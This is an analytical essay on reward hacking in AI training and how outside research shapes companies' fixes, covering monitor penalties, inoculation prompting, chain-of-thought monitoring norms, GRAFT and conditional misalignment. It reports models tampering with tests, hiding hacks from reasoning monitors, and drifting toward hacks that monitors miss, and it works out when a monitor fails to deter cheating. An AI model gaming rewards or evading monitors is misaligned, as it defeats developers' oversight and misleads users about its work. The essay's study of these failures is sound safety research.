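Leading companies already publish much of what smaller developers need. For example, the closest earlier work cited in the paper on Qwen's monitor came from OpenAI. An outside team that published the same general idea in 2026 would have added almost nothing, because smaller developers could already have read OpenAI's paper.

The SWE-bench repair is a better example of what outsiders can add, because it was working code that both Xiaomi and Qwen had used by February 2026. The leading companies mostly publish ideas and accounts of what went wrong, and they have little reason to maintain free tools for their rivals. So an outside team will usually add more by releasing and maintaining code or clean environments than by describing another method.

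That advantage may shrink, though. Qwen, Xiaomi and Poolside published useful information about reward hacking in 2026. As more developers do this, a small company is more likely to find what it needs without help from a university or nonprofit.

### If careless developers ignore them

Some critics argue that without regulation, publishing safety methods could make matters worse. Careful companies would adopt the methods and slow down, while careless ones would ignore them and pull ahead. The careless companies would then extend their lead by attracting more investment and using their better models for research, and they might end up building the most powerful AI.

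A serious worry is that only careful companies will pay for safeguards that are expensive and do little for the product, such as the extra monitoring OpenAI now runs during training. Those companies would then be at a disadvantage, at least until an accident makes the careless ones regret skipping the safeguards.

This argument is much less convincing for a fix that improves the product. Qwen's monitored model solved 50% more bugs without detected cheating than the unmonitored one, so a developer that skips such a monitor may end up with a worse model. Customers will eventually notice if a coding agent can fix only bugs whose answers are already online.

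Careless developers may still prefer the higher score. IQuest's mistake added about five points to its result, and Qwen's overall pass rate was higher without the monitor. Outside researchers can reduce this temptation by repairing the benchmark. Once everyone has to use the repaired version, a model that depends on the leak loses its advantage, even if its developer has never read a safety paper.

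As with RLHF, a fix that improves the product also makes models more capable. Someone who thinks competition from open-weight developers makes AI more dangerous should count that gain as a drawback of publishing.

The available evidence probably overstates how common adoption is, because developers that write long technical reports about reward hacking are likely to be the ones that take it seriously. A company that releases a model with no such report might have copied every public fix or none.

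### If users can retrain the model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which may undo a fix. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

That figure is about safeguards against misuse, which criminals have a reason to remove. Very few people want a coding assistant that fakes its work, so the greater danger is that a company will accidentally teach the model to cheat while customising it.

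Xiaomi trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, in environments that still contained the later history of each project. As training went on, the model used more and more commands associated with looking up the answer. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* counts these commands by keyword, so some may have had legitimate uses. The experiment also doesn't test whether training can erase an earlier fix, because Qwen3-32B was not one of the models Qwen trained with its 2026 defences. But it suggests that companies that customise models need clean environments too, and they may be less able than Qwen or Xiaomi to build their own.

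A downloaded model also stays as it is until its user replaces it. OpenAI can move all its customers to a corrected model, while someone running an old copy of Qwen may never hear that a better one exists. A published fix therefore reaches users of downloaded models gradually, as they switch to new versions.

### How to measure the spread of a fix

The simplest approach is to read developers' technical reports and record which defences each developer describes, when it adopted them and where it says they came from. Counting academic citations alone would miss the SWE-bench repair in Qwen's February report and give every paper cited in June the same credit. Copied code, identical lists of blocked commands and direct statements such as Xiaomi's are much better evidence.

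Maintainers can also track the use of released code. Raw download counts are misleading because automated systems may download the same file thousands of times. A count of the different organisations still downloading the outdated version would be more useful. If the SWE-bench maintainers had published that count, readers might have learned how many other developers were making IQuest's mistake.

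The best evidence would come from comparing a developer's models from before and after it adopted the fix. Researchers could test each model with and without access to leaked answers, as Cursor did, and see whether the newer model's score falls by less when access is blocked. This is easier with open-weight models because researchers can still run the old versions, whereas companies often withdraw old closed models.

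A fall in cheating might have other causes, so researchers also need a comparison. Suppose that after a developer adopts the public repair, its models look up answers in project history in 5% of attempts instead of 20%. Over the same period, tampering with tests, which the repair doesn't address, falls from 10% to 8%. If looking up answers would also have fallen by a fifth without the repair, to 16%, then the repair accounts for 11 of the 15 percentage points of the decline. But a model that can no longer look up answers may tamper with tests instead. Tampering would then fall less than it would have without the repair, and the repair would seem more effective than it was.

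Finally, the estimate has to account for how much people use each model. In the example, five developers each got a repair six months sooner, for a total of 30 months of earlier protection. If each developer's models get only 5% as much use as a leading developer's, those 30 months are worth as much as 1.5 months of earlier protection at a leading developer. They would be worth more if the smaller developers' models were used for more dangerous work or had fewer other safeguards. Because so much use of open-weight models is hidden, the 5% figure could easily be several times too high or too low, which may matter more than any error in the six-month figure.

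## Can outside research change which fix companies choose?

Two companies can both stop a model from tampering with a timer, but use different fixes that leave their models behaving very differently on other tasks. Outside research that leads a company to choose the better fix can therefore be valuable even if the company would have fixed the problem just as soon without it.

Suppose a coding model keeps editing the script that times its programs. The company could move the script out of the model's reach, penalise the edits, or have experts or a stronger model read each program and judge whether it is really faster. It could also use inoculation prompting, which here means leaving the script in place and telling the model during training that editing it is allowed. With any of these fixes, customers would probably stop seeing faked timings.

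| Fix | What happens to the hack in training | Main cost to the company | Known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the environment | It no longer scores | Engineers' time and delays | Models find routes that are still open |
| Better supervision | It scores only if it fools a more careful judge | Expert time or computing for each attempt | Models may learn to please the judge |
| Penalising detected hacks | It scores badly when the monitor catches it | Running the monitor, and often a lower test score | Training can favour hacks the monitor misses |
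| Inoculation prompting | It still scores, but as something the instructions allowed | An extra sentence in the training prompts | The model still learns to cheat, and may do so again in similar contexts |

### Repairing environments and judging work more carefully

Once a company repairs an environment, the hack no longer earns reward, so training stops reinforcing it and the computing goes towards teaching the model the task instead. The main drawbacks are the engineers' time and the delay, such as when Anthropic froze its environments for a month in April 2026. Companies also have to check the environments they buy. Utah Teapot, a pseudonymous writer in the data industry, reported that Anthropic had paused some purchases because vendors' environments were so faulty. The report relies on unnamed contacts, but it is consistent with what Anthropic found during the freeze.

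Some fixes are fairly simple. When Anthropic trained a version of its Opus model on 80 environments it knew were hackable, making a task impossible raised the model's cheating rate from 37% to 97%. A company might therefore prevent a good deal of cheating by removing impossible tasks or by giving the model credit for saying it can't do them.

Repair removes only the routes to the answer that someone has found. Qwen's and Xiaomi's agents both found new routes after their developers had removed the old ones.

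A careful judge can catch tricks that nobody has listed, but is expensive. If a training run contains a million attempts and an expert who earns $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all would cost $25 million. Checking 1% would cost $250,000 but miss most of the cheating. An AI judge is cheaper, though it may share the model's blind spots. Rogero suggests that checking code, rather than writing it, may increasingly hold back progress as agents become too capable for existing tools to verify their work.

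A model can also learn to score higher with a better grader without doing better work, as when Mythos Preview added excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a way to get more out of limited high-quality supervision. Developers label training tasks by how they will evaluate the answers, so that the model learns to associate each label with a standard of work. They hope to later request a stricter standard than they could practically enforce throughout training. The two experiments were deliberately small, so a company would have little reason yet to rely on the method in an expensive training run.

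### Penalising the hacks a monitor catches

A penalty suits a company with a deadline because engineers can leave the environment as it is. Whether it makes honest work the better strategy depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and an honest attempt passes with probability q. A hack always passes unless the monitor catches it, which happens with probability d and costs the model c points. Cheating then earns more on average than honest work when:

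d < (1 − q) / (1 + c)

If c is 1 and honest attempts pass 90% of the time, honesty has a higher expected reward than hacking as long as the monitor catches more than 5% of hacks. If honest attempts pass only 20% of the time, the monitor has to catch more than 40%. On an impossible task, it has to catch more than half.

Hacks also differ in how easily a monitor catches them. On the task with a 20% pass rate, an obvious hack that the monitor catches 80% of the time earns −0.6 points on average, an honest attempt earns 0.2, and a subtle hack that the monitor catches 10% of the time earns 0.8. Training would push the model away from the obvious hack and towards the subtle one, and the number of hacks the company detects would fall sharply.

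*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety rules in general. If breaking a rule still increases reward after penalties, training can favour a model that treats the rule as an obstacle and ignores what it reveals about the developer's intentions. A better monitor helps, but further training may also make the model better at evading it. Separate alignment training may not be enough either, because a model that can recognise such training may follow the rules only during it. The paper analyses incentives and doesn't show how often real models turn out this way.

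Larger penalties might instead teach the model to avoid legitimate but unusual solutions, which would make it less useful. For example, if the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts and each flag deducts 10 points, an honest attempt at the same task earns about −0.3 points on average.

Companies know about these risks. When Anthropic added a classifier to its higher-risk environments in August, it modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

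### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

The choice of fix matters more because reward hacking can spread far beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Rogero's summary, after a model learned to hack its rewards, it became drastically more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research.

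Sholto Douglas of Anthropic offers an explanation he calls "very handwavy". A model that generalises well may store related ideas together, because this is efficient. Training that strengthens cheating might then also strengthen other behaviour that the model associates with being bad.

Ordinary safety training with RLHF stopped the misbehaviour in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. A company that tested the model mainly by talking to it would have concluded that the training had worked, and might then have given the model access to important code.

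Inoculation prompting was more successful. With it, a model that hacked was following its instructions instead of defying them. The developers could still see which environments could be hacked, because the model kept exploiting them.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models became more misaligned once they began to hack, while models that never learned to hack did not. Models that hacked under an inoculation prompt had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that never hacked. Training a model on synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour sounds almost equivalent, but it did not stop the misalignment from spreading, even though the model adopted this belief and tended to keep it in a debate. Before these experiments, a company choosing between the two methods would have had little reason to expect such different results.

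An earlier set of experiments, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggests that the content of the instruction matters. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on coding examples that all contained cheating. Adding an instruction that encouraged cheating reduced the model's later cheating and increased its rate of correct solutions. Two of the four instructions left the model better than it had been before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well. The benefit was slight on Mixtral, another open model.

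Telling a finished model not to cheat is much less effective. In METR's 2025 tests, a model cheated in 80% of attempts both with the original prompt and when METR asked it not to cheat. It cheated in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Researchers don't understand well why inoculation prompting works, and its protection is incomplete. The models in *Countdown-Code* almost never cheated without the extra sentence, but they were still able to, and a user's prompt that happened to resemble the sentence might bring the cheating back. Rogero also cites Jan Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common remedies can hide this wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation as one layer of protection among several.

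Inoculation also doesn't recover the training time lost to cheating, so companies still have a commercial reason to repair environments. An outside group that persuaded a company to inoculate its models could do harm if the company then repaired fewer environments.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A monitor can read a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating. If a company penalises the model for what the monitor finds, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

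*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts in the model's work was accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and none of Google's production models came from it.

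During training, open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone reading the reasoning would miss about four times as many hacks, even though the wording suggested a large improvement. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, so reading its reasoning remained useful.

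In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, hack-related wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall in such wording. The penalty may not have caused the rise in hacking, since training in faulty environments can cause that by itself. Google cited the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### The norm against training on written reasoning

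Much of the early evidence for this norm came from inside OpenAI. In March 2025, company researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a weaker model could catch a stronger model's reward hacking by reading its chain of thought, and that this could work far better than looking only at its actions and outputs. Adding the monitor to the training score produced more capable and better-behaved agents after a small amount of training. But training against the monitor could also teach a model to stop mentioning its hacks while "only slightly reducing" how often it hacked, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*.

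Mowshowitz popularised the lesson in his essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argued that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the method they use to detect misbehaviour, because that would teach the model to defeat the method.

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) made a broader case, asking developers to consider how their decisions would affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning and to report on that ability, which it warned might not last. Its authors came from competing companies and outside groups, and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and, as Fortune (2025) noted, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the European Union's code of practice turns the request for reports into a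 filing to its AI Office.

Safety arguments plausibly changed a company's choice of fix here. Light training against a monitor can improve a model, so a company under pressure would have had a reason to do it. But people inside the companies did much of the research and persuasion, so outsiders can claim only part of the credit. Readable reasoning also helps the companies find faults in training, so they have their own reason to keep it.

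Companies have found the norm against training on written reasoning easier to accept than to follow. Anthropic accidentally broke it in several percent of its runs, traced the problem to several faulty settings in its training software, and added technical safeguards in April 2026. The accidents don't seem to have done much damage so far. Google made a similar mistake, so a free tool that detects such faults before training starts might now be more useful than another paper in favour of the norm.

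The norm is weaker where companies change how a model reasons rather than what they reward. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that such a model passes its work through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. More of its reasoning can therefore happen in a form people can't read. Kahn cites studies in which these models matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives companies a considerable commercial incentive to adopt the technique.

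Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Pachocki replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring and had kept the depth of its current models' computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) also reports that OpenAI disputed the claim that the technique might have made the model's thinking less transparent.

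Given Pachocki's figure, a serious breach is less likely. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation between one word and the next, as does making a model larger. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* compares a model with 32 layers used twice to one with 64 layers used once, and finds no reason the first should be harder to monitor.

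The stronger worry is that the limit may not last. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of passes later. If it could, the limit would remain only as long as the company chose to keep it. Geoffrey Irving reported that specialists he had consulted thought a limit on depth gives much protection only if it is very low. But the largest published model of this kind uses only two passes, which suggests that more passes may not always be worthwhile.

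Astra's monitoring problems come only partly from its design. OpenAI's system card says models of this class could evade the company's reasoning monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when testers told them to try. It also says Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

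The industry has no standard yet for how much hidden reasoning is too much. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to help write one, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Outsiders could write such a standard, and no single company has much reason to pay for it.

### Would repairing every environment be enough?

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation asked how far Anthropic's August account of its training problems supported a policy of "just fix the RL envs". He said such a policy made up a large part of his remaining hope for making AI safe by ordinary engineering. Oliver Habryka replied, and Mowshowitz recommended Habryka's answer and added two objections.

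Mowshowitz's first objection is that companies can't remove every fault from their environments. He thinks Anthropic had probably done better than its competitors, yet it still flagged more than 10% of its environments. Reducing that to 1% would be worthwhile, but models would find the remaining faults.

Mowshowitz also argues that repair would leave other problems unsolved. The Opus model that Anthropic had trained to hack did slightly better than before on an automated test of its overall alignment. He thinks this makes it unlikely that removing hacks would cure a model's other faults. But he also takes the result as a sign that the test is flawed, and a test that misses serious misbehaviour can't show that hacking has no wider effects.

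The experiment differs from the one by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which misbehaviour spread widely. The hacking Opus mostly behaved normally until it saw a chance to earn a reward. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic found this more worrying, because the model was hard to detect in normal use but would still carry out nearly every step of a simulated version of the Hugging Face incident.

One reader objected that a company can use imperfect environments if it catches cheating often enough that cheating doesn't raise a model's expected reward, much as police deter crime without preventing all of it. This works only if the model can't learn which environments are safe to cheat in. Another reader thought that capable models would learn to seek reward even where cheating was impossible, because working out what the scorer rewards is a quick way to score well.

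A mathematical framework from December 2026 supports that second concern. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

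Suppose a company divides 10,000 training attempts equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one of them can be practiced in up to 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, the maximum falls to 10. The habit of working out what the scorer rewards is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can also make reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out rare.

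So a company that replaced a few broken environments with many sound ones could reduce cheating and still strengthen the model's habit of seeking reward. That habit would lead to good work in the sound environments, but it might lead to cheating in a customer's system with a poorly written test. Fixing environments would still be worthwhile, but the company would also need some way to influence why the model behaves well.

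Direct evidence that RL makes models favor their graders over their users is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research taught versions of o3 that their graders would reward something different from what their users wanted, and found that versions with more RL were more likely to do what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo's developers publish versions from before and after RL, so outside researchers can look for the conditions under which RL produces it.

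### How to estimate influence over a choice

The value of changing a company's choice depends on three quantities:

influence = change in the probability of the better choice × difference in outcome × months the choice lasts

Suppose a company has a 30% chance of repairing its environments instead of relying on penalties, and outside evidence raises that chance to 50%. Suppose also that repair prevents 80% of the harm from cheating, and penalties prevent 40%. If the choice lasts 10 months, the evidence is worth 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4) × 10 = 0.8 developer-months of a fix that prevents all the harm. Bringing in the penalties four months sooner would be worth 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 developer-months.

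Influencing which fix a company chooses can still be worth more than speeding one up. If the company builds its training software around the repaired environments and keeps the design for 30 months, the value rises to 2.4 developer-months. It also rises if the penalties would have made things worse, for example by hiding so much cheating that the company gave its models too much freedom, increasing the harm by 20%. The difference in outcome would then be 1.0, and even a choice that lasted 10 months would be worth 2 developer-months.

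The months credited to the research should stop when the company would have changed its mind anyway. A company can easily drop an inoculation prompt before its next training run, but it may keep a rebuilt set of environments for years. A norm can last even longer, though it could end quickly if a competitor offers a cheaper model.

Dated documents are a good way to estimate how much outside research changed the probability that a company would choose a particular fix. If a company's plans already favoured repair before an outside paper came out, the paper deserves little credit for the choice. In Astra's case, The Information reported that OpenAI was already limiting its use of recurrent depth, so the critics who responded to that report didn't cause the limit, though the older norm may have. The critics more plausibly prompted Pachocki's disclosure of the model's depth, which came within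 hours.

Staff can explain what the documents leave out, such as which options they considered and who objected. Interviewing several people separately helps, because any one of them may credit outside work out of politeness or forget having once preferred another option. Even honest accounts can conflict. Years after the early work on RLHF, Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about what OpenAI would have done without it.

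Companies have chosen different fixes, which allows a comparison. Qwen's team built a monitor that penalises suspicious steps, while Xiaomi put much of its effort into searching its environments for weaknesses. If similar companies made the same choice whether or not they had seen a piece of evidence, the evidence probably had little influence. But companies also differ in money, staff and customers, so a gap between their models may have little to do with the fix.

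Outside researchers can estimate the difference in outcome more cleanly by training copies of one open-weight model, each with a different fix, and comparing the copies' honest pass rates, remaining cheating and behaviour on unrelated tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* reports a similar comparison for inoculation prompts and synthetic documents. The results might not hold for much larger models, but a company could repeat the comparison on one of its own models before choosing a fix.

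## Do tools built for visible failures work on invisible ones?

Researchers can apply different fixes to copies of a model and compare which copy cheats least, but they can only measure the kinds of cheating they know to look for. Nothing prompts a company to fix the rest, so its own fix might not arrive for years. Outside work that also reduced this undetected cheating could therefore be worth more than work that only fixed the visible kind sooner.

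Suppose an outside method removes a visible failure four months before the company would have, and also halves an equally harmful failure that nobody would otherwise have noticed for two years. Removing the visible failure early is worth 4 developer-months, and halving the invisible one is worth 12.

But the company's own fix for the visible failure might have reduced the invisible one too. If that fix would have removed 30% of the invisible failure after the first 4 months, the outside method gets credit for removing 50% in each of those months and only 20% in each of the next 20. The invisible part is then worth 6 developer-months instead of 12. After the lead time, the outside method adds value only if it transfers better than the company's fix would have.

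### The transfer ratio

A simple way to measure transfer is:

transfer ratio = proportional fall in failures hidden from the method's builders ÷ proportional fall in failures they worked on

Suppose a coding model tampers with timers in 20% of attempts and with saved test results in 8%. Engineers who know only about the timers develop a fix. Timer tampering falls by 75%, to 5% of attempts, and tampering with saved results falls by 37.5%, also to 5%. The transfer ratio is 37.5/75, or 0.5. If tampering with saved results had risen to 14% instead, the ratio would be −1.

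The fairest comparison is with a copy of the model that had the same training without the fix, because training alone can change both rates. For a detector, the equivalent ratio is the share of hidden failures it catches divided by the share of known failures it catches. A detector that catches 80% of timer edits, which its builders knew about, and 20% of the tampering they weren't told about has a ratio of 0.25.

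### Confining what a model learns from cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called GRAFT on models whose monitors had deliberate blind spots. GRAFT adds two small sets of neurons to each layer of a model and leaves the original model unchanged. When the monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training changes only the first set. When the monitor flags nothing, training changes both. After training, the researchers delete the first set and keep the second.

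The main difference from a penalty is that a flagged attempt keeps its full score, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. But undetected cheating still changes the set the researchers keep, so deleting the other set may not get rid of it.

In the largest RL test, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles in a coding environment that allowed three kinds of cheating. The monitor always caught one kind and never caught the other two. The model cheated in 4.7% of attempts before RL. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the detectable kind disappeared, but one of the hidden kinds rose from 1.6% of attempts to about 26%. With GRAFT, the model cheated in 1.6% of attempts overall after training. In a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

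A developer would have had trouble seeing the problem with the penalty. Leaving GRAFT aside, a developer who chose the best model by pass rate and detected cheating would have picked a penalised one that actually cheated in 28% of attempts.

This test is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because the hidden kinds of cheating never became common while GRAFT was training the model. The detectable kind already earned the maximum score, so training did little to push the model toward anything else, and there was little hidden cheating for the deletion to remove.

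Six toy environments provide a better test. In one, a very small model answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and the reward mistakenly gave extra points for filler words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor didn't detect "indeed", so when training penalised the filler words it did detect, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time. GRAFT avoided this, and across the six environments it reduced both detectable and hidden cheating to about zero. The part of the model that the researchers kept also had some training with the penalty, so GRAFT may not account for the whole reduction.

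Ward and colleagues also gave the models from the puzzle experiment programming problems from LeetCode, where other ways of cheating were possible. We can roughly calculate transfer ratios from their figures, using the model trained without any fix as the comparison.

| Training on the puzzles | Cheating of the kind the monitor could catch | Other cheating | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 11.5% | |
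| No fix | 19.2% | 43.7% | |
| Penalty | 0.4% | 38.9% | 0.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 0.5% | 24.3% | 0.5 |
| GRAFT, ignoring the monitor | 1.9% | 22.6% | 0.5 |
| GRAFT | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.8 |

All the methods almost eliminated the kind of cheating the monitor could catch, but their effects on other cheating differed greatly. GRAFT reduced other cheating to slightly below its level before training. It seems to have removed what the model learned from the puzzles and left most of the cheating the model already did.

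These ratios are uncertain because most rows average only three training runs and the penalised models varied a lot. GRAFT's training also gave it an advantage by including honest practice on LeetCode problems, to keep the remaining part of the model working by itself. That practice probably isn't the whole explanation, because the version that ignored the monitor differed from GRAFT only in how it handled flagged attempts, and it cheated more than twice as often.

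GRAFT can also fail. In one of the toy environments, the researchers swapped the words the monitor caught with the ones it missed, and the finished model cheated about 60% of the time. The same swap made little difference in two other environments, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the cheating. A method's transfer ratio may therefore depend on which failures are visible.

Letting a model cheat during training can also keep it from learning the task. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every attempt and so never practised sorting. GRAFT couldn't correct this, and a penalty did slightly better. A company might reasonably reject a method that makes its model worse at the work it sells, so a high transfer ratio doesn't guarantee adoption.

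The researchers tried a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but trained it on recorded examples instead of by RL. Half the examples contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When they later told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT version never did, while a version trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30%. But the researchers chose the labelled examples at random, so the unlabelled ones contained the same kinds of cheating. The result suggests that a few labels can do a lot to prevent cheating, which is useful if labels are expensive, but we can't learn much from it about kinds of cheating that no label covers.

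Transfer may also vary between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. When researchers trained models on examples of cheating, the cheating spread to other problems much more readily in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. If different kinds of cheating are more closely linked in GPT-OSS, removing one kind might remove more of the others. GRAFT's main results come from Qwen models, so they could understate or overstate how well GRAFT would work on other models.

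### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

A fix can also hide a failure from the people testing for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples, such as code with security holes, and then misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Three common remedies each made the models look fine or nearly fine on standard questions, but the models still misbehaved when a question resembled the original bad examples.

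In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. For example, it answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned.

The remedies differed in how much misbehavior remained. Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations worked well on standard questions, where GPT-4o misbehaved less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when the instructions asked for answers in a format that resembled code, it misbehaved 25.0% of the time. Cutting the share of insecure code to 20% reduced this only to 22.3%.

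Training the model on harmless conversations afterwards was much more effective. After 10,000 of them, misbehaviour with the code-like format had fallen to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate on standard questions, but far below 25%, so this remedy seems to have transferred well.

After inoculation prompting, the instruction used in training could bring the misbehaviour back, and so could some harmless instructions. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, misbehaved when told to be a direct, honest assistant. In another experiment, even an instruction that meant the opposite of the training prompt sometimes worked as a trigger.

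These were small experiments that used recorded examples rather than RL, so the problem may be less severe in the training that companies do. It shrank when the experiments included two features of that training. GPT-4.1 misbehaved under the original instruction 11.6% of the time after learning from its own answers, compared with 21.6% after learning from another model's. Including written reasoning in the training examples lowered a DeepSeek model's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues think these differences help explain why inoculation prompting worked better at Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%.

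Realistic training doesn't eliminate the problem, though. In the same Anthropic research, ordinary safety training brought misbehaviour in chats to zero but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model worked as an agent, a transfer ratio of about 0.3 in the worst cases. Similarly, Anthropic's hacking Opus model mostly behaved normally until it saw a reward to earn.

Someone who doesn't know what bad examples a model learned from is unlikely to guess which cues to test. A company can search its own training data for those examples, but outsiders usually can't. An outside group could still build a tool that generates suitable tests from training data, and a company could run the tool without revealing its data.

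### Groundwork or cover-up

Researchers disagree about whether fixing visible failures helps with hidden ones. Christiano's case for RLHF was partly that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can see where it breaks. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that it is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw of a method nobody has tried, especially when models have many ordinary faults. Debate and other proposals for supervising more capable AI share parts with RLHF, such as learning a score from expensive human judgments. People who have made one complicated method work are also better prepared to make the next one work.

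An opponent might say that RLHF hides the symptoms researchers need to study, because it trains a model to avoid what looks bad to a rater. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or give a model a weak supervisor and have a stronger one check the results. Ward and colleagues similarly gave their models a monitor with a blind spot and kept a complete test for themselves. Christiano also doubts that leaving a superficial problem in place forces anyone to look for a deep solution, because developers would use a cruder fix.

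A commenter on *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* worries that the usual ways of fixing visible problems make the hidden ones "actively worse", with RLHF as the main example. The commenter doesn't worry much that fixing visible problems will make people overconfident, which was part of Wei Dai's concern.

The penalty in the puzzle experiment did that by making a rare, hidden kind of cheating common. But GRAFT used the same monitor without that effect. So the objection seems strongest against fixes that reward a model for not getting caught, and weaker against fixes that remove the opportunity to cheat or limit what the model learns from cheating. RLHF can also reward a model for not getting caught when raters can't tell good work from work that only looks good.

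A weakness of the groundwork argument is that it can justify almost any work on current models. Repairing one leaky benchmark teaches researchers little about supervising an AI that knows more than they do, but they could learn a good deal from an experiment that measures how a fix affects hidden cheating, even if the fix turns out badly.

Some researchers recommend that people outside the companies look for fixes for reward hacking that don't depend on detecting it. Such fixes would have to stop a model from knowingly cheating even when nobody can tell which attempts were dishonest. Companies will probably prefer to pay for better data and closer supervision, which leaves this work more neglected. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* quotes Anthropic's Sara Price as saying that strengthening environments has been the company's main defence against reward hacks, which fits that prediction. Fixes that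 don't depend on detection should also remain useful when models' work becomes too difficult for people to check.

The simplest version is to ask the model whether it cheated and lower its score if it says yes. This relies on the model knowing it cheated and admitting it. METR found o3 willing to admit it, but AISI got less reliable answers from the models it questioned. Training on the answers could also teach a model to deny cheating. A separate copy that isn't being trained could answer instead, but it might not recognise tricks the model has learned since the copy was made.

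### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools might reveal hidden failures without relying on what a model writes. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. It now puts more of its effort into research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, in which it matters what the model was representing internally when it acted.

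The Jacobian lens is a current tool that reads out concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It averages how changes at many positions in a text affect the model's later output, but some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the model's internal states into groups, fits a separate lens to each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps a model used in its reasoning. They present the result as preliminary, but the code and lenses are public, so outside researchers can test whether they detect cheating.

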